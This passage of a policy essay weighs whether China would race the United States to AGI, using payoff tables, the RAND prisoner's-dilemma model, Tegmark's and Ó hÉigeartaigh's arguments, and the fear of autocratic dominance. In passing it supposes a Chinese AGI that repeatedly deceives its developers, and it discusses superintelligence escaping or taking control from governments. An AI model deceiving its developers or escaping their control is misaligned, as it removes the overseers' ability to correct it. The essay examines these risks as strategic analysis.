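If a rival is a few months away, sprinting may bring a larger gain and add less risk. It might stop the rival from taking a lasting lead. If that lead would be as bad as one's own would be good, and sprinting makes it 10 percentage points less likely, this adds another 10 to the gain. A rival that is already sprinting may also cause a disaster whatever anyone else does, so a second sprint might add only 2 points of risk instead of 5.

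| Situation | Gain from sprinting | Added harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival, 10% chance of a lasting lead | 10 | 25 | Hold back |
| No close rival, 50% chance | 50 | 25 | Sprint |
| Rival months away and holding back, 10% chance | 10 + 10 = 20 | 25 | Hold back |
| Rival months away and sprinting, 10% chance | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2% × 500 = 10 | Sprint |

In the last two rows, the government has the same beliefs about a lasting lead, and it sprints only because its rival does. So a China that was sceptical about AGI could still join a race, possibly because of a false report that an American lab had abandoned its safety rules.

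A close rival can also have the opposite effect. If each country could copy the other within months, neither would expect a lead to last. If sprinting changed each country's chance of a lasting lead by only 2 points, the total gain would be 4, and China would do better to hold back even if its rival sprinted. Leaders who were confident in their spies and engineers might well see it this way.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached similar conclusions at RAND with a more formal model. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The first country receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first, which is less than a half. Any acceleration imposes a cost c on both countries. Accelerating against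 a cautious rival pays if:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose c is 25, x is 0.3 and being first is worth 100 more than being second. The left side is then 0.2 × 100, or 20, so both countries can safely hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same. If being first is worth 200 more, the left side is 40, and both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did. In either case, once one country accelerates, the other should too, because it will suffer the cost anyway.

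In a second version, the countries choose again each round, and AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint is easier if AGI seems far away and ordinary progress is profitable. This fits China's current behaviour quite well, since China can gain a great deal by spreading existing AI through its economy. It is also a reason to expect less restraint as AGI gets closer.

The model's main weakness here is that it treats the two countries as identical. China has fewer chips, so a sprint would probably improve its chances less. Abraham and colleagues also mention that the follower might have the advantage, because it can learn cheaply from the leader. Chinese companies have done this in many industries. A government that expected them to do it again with AGI would have less reason to risk a disaster in order to come first.

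In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to the usual values in such models. They argue that racing increases the risks of war, misuse and loss of control so much that even the likely winner would be better off not racing. They accept that racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible because each country can influence what the other does. Their argument is good advice for governments but is weaker as a prediction of how governments will act. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was losing to a rival. With the numbers above, leaders who were certain that sprinting would bring a lasting lead would accept an added risk of up to 20%.

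### Would the Party avoid AGI to protect its own power?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks China has little reason to build AGI. In a December 2024 CNBC report, republished as Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, he argued that the Chinese government would refuse to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist, "because they want to be in control". In an interview for Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he asked why Beijing would let a company build something that could take away its power.

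Tegmark supported this with a story he had heard from Elon Musk. In early 2023, Musk supposedly told senior Chinese officials that if anyone built such a superintelligence, it would control China in place of the Communist Party. Some of the officials had never thought about this and reacted strongly, and less than a month later China issued its first AI regulations. CNBC asked the Chinese foreign ministry and Tesla about the story but published no confirmation from either.

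Musk had told part of it himself. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* (2023) reported that he gave the warning during a trip to China in May of that year. Tangermann of the website Futurism quoted him as saying, "I think that did resonate." So the conversation probably happened. But unless Musk had an earlier meeting that nobody reported, the regulations can't have been a response to it, because the Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April, weeks before he arrived. The draft rules dealt mostly with what chatbots could say, and China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

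Musk also had business reasons to describe Chinese officials as thoughtful. Edgerton reports that Musk admitted to "some vested interests in China" when he said Beijing wanted to cooperate on regulating AI. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who took part in the same conversation, doubted that China had ever been constructive in global institutions.

The argument doesn't depend on the story. The Party does put its own survival first, and Xi has warned in public about loss of control. Some respected Chinese scientists are more worried than he is. In a conversation with the American senator Bernie Sanders, published by Pekingnology, the Beijing safety researcher Zeng Yi called it "really dangerous" to continue as now without scientific evidence of how to stay safe. He added that even current AI could cause a catastrophe because people misunderstand it. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University,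 who has led a government committee of experts on AI governance since 2019, also took part. Experts like these can warn officials, but they can't stop a project.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China gave CNBC the best reply to Tegmark. She said similar predictions about the internet had all been wrong, and she expected China to try to dominate AGI while strictly limiting what it could do at home. The Party's heavy use of AI in surveillance and its tolerance of AGI research both support her view. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from an American think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, names two Chinese institutes that openly aim at AGI: BIGAI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which works on basic research and training. The government would be unlikely to support them if it had decided AGI was too dangerous to build.

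Tegmark's reasoning also has a gap, because an American AGI could threaten the Party too. In the model above, fear of losing power makes both a disaster and losing to a rival worse. Which fear would be stronger depends on how close the rival was and how controllable the system looked.

Tegmark made a narrower and more persuasive claim at Web Summit, that China would not use AGI on a large scale until it had safety standards that prevented a loss of control. This is plausible for important decisions, which officials would want to keep for themselves, and even more plausible for superintelligence, which might be impossible to supervise. If a Chinese AGI repeatedly deceived its developers, leaders might well refuse to let them build anything stronger, but by then the AGI would already exist.

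### Would a Chinese lead entrench autocracy abroad?

Many Americans who want to stay ahead of China fear a permanent dictatorship more than an economic loss. Dario Amodei has hoped that democracies could use AI to gain a lasting advantage and create an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote two starker warnings. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Amodei's hope in their account of the belief that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the rest. As they describe it, the argument has three steps:

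1. AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up.
2. The leader turns this advantage into weapons or hacking tools that could defeat every other country.
3. The leader uses them to impose its own system or to prevent anyone from challenging it.

All three have to be true. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 12.5% chance, which is low but frightening for a permanent outcome.

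The first step is especially uncertain for China because an automated researcher needs computing power to run experiments. An American lab a few months behind a Chinese one could have far more chips and might overtake it. The second step would require overcoming nuclear deterrence. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to beat. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and compare humans trying to judge what superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon's argument is much more likely to hold for AGI, which still needs factories and time.

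The third step depends on what China wants, and scholars disagree about whether its aims would grow with its power. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, raises a practical problem with this step. Gwern asks what Americans would do if they reached AGI a year before China. They could launch massive cyberattacks, threaten war, share the technology or enjoy faster economic growth while China caught up. He suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest. The same question applies to Beijing. To make a temporary lead permanent, China's leaders would have to take enormous risks within a year or so, and they might prefer to get rich and hope to stay ahead.

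But AGI could make autocracies more secure without any of them conquering the world. It would strengthen surveillance inside China, and Beijing could sell the same tools to governments that already buy its surveillance technology. This version of the fear could come true in the first few years of AGI, and it fits what China already does. It applies to China and its customers, not to countries with their own AI and working elections.

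If China and the United States reached AGI at about the same time, the world would probably be divided between their systems, with neither able to impose its own. A long Chinese lead in superintelligence would be much more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator, in the United States. That possibility weakens the case for racing to prevent a Chinese monopoly, though it doesn't make such a monopoly any safer.

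### Is the race an American invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has argued that China isn't racing towards superintelligence or lasting world dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They largely agree, noting that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that there is far less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They add that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which gain if officials believe in a race. Even the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in one, since it allowed sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China.

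Most of the evidence up to late 2026 supports this view of the Chinese government, which has shown no clear sign of a national sprint to AGI. The view fits Chinese companies less well, since the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba openly pursue AGI. Several Chinese labs could be racing even though the government is mostly interested in using AI in factories. SCSP's two institutes are weaker evidence than they seem, because neither has the resources of a large company.

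The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China might look relaxed about AGI because it lacks the chips to race. A government that wanted AGI urgently but lacked chips would build chip factories, help its labs rent hardware abroad and praise openness, all of which China has done. A government with little interest in AGI might do the same. The two would behave differently only if China suddenly had enough compute, or if someone else reached AGI. The first year of a very large supply of Chinese-made chips would therefore be a useful test.

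Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the present, a race could begin later. Gwern expects an American AGI to shock Xi into declaring a national emergency and trying to build a Chinese one within a year. The Politburo's quick reactions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek make this believable, though obtaining millions of chips would be much harder than holding a study session. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race might be enough to start one. Chinese officials can read such talk in President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and in a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

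The "triple risk" in the title of their paper is losing the race, starting a war and losing control of superintelligence. They wrote it as advice to Washington, but Chinese leaders would face the same dangers, with fewer chips and a greater chance of losing the race. The paper's most practical proposal is for countries to share research on keeping AI under control, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it wanted to prevent a Soviet accident too. China would almost certainly use American AI safety research if it were freely available, but would be slower to share its own if that revealed how a Chinese AGI worked.

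Other researchers doubt that anyone can control the pace of a race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disasters whether or not it wins. A version of this approach would suit Beijing, which could protect its power grid, nuclear command and computer networks against a foreign AGI without first deciding whether AGI was near. Chinese leaders who felt able to survive an American lead would also have less reason to rush to build AGI first.
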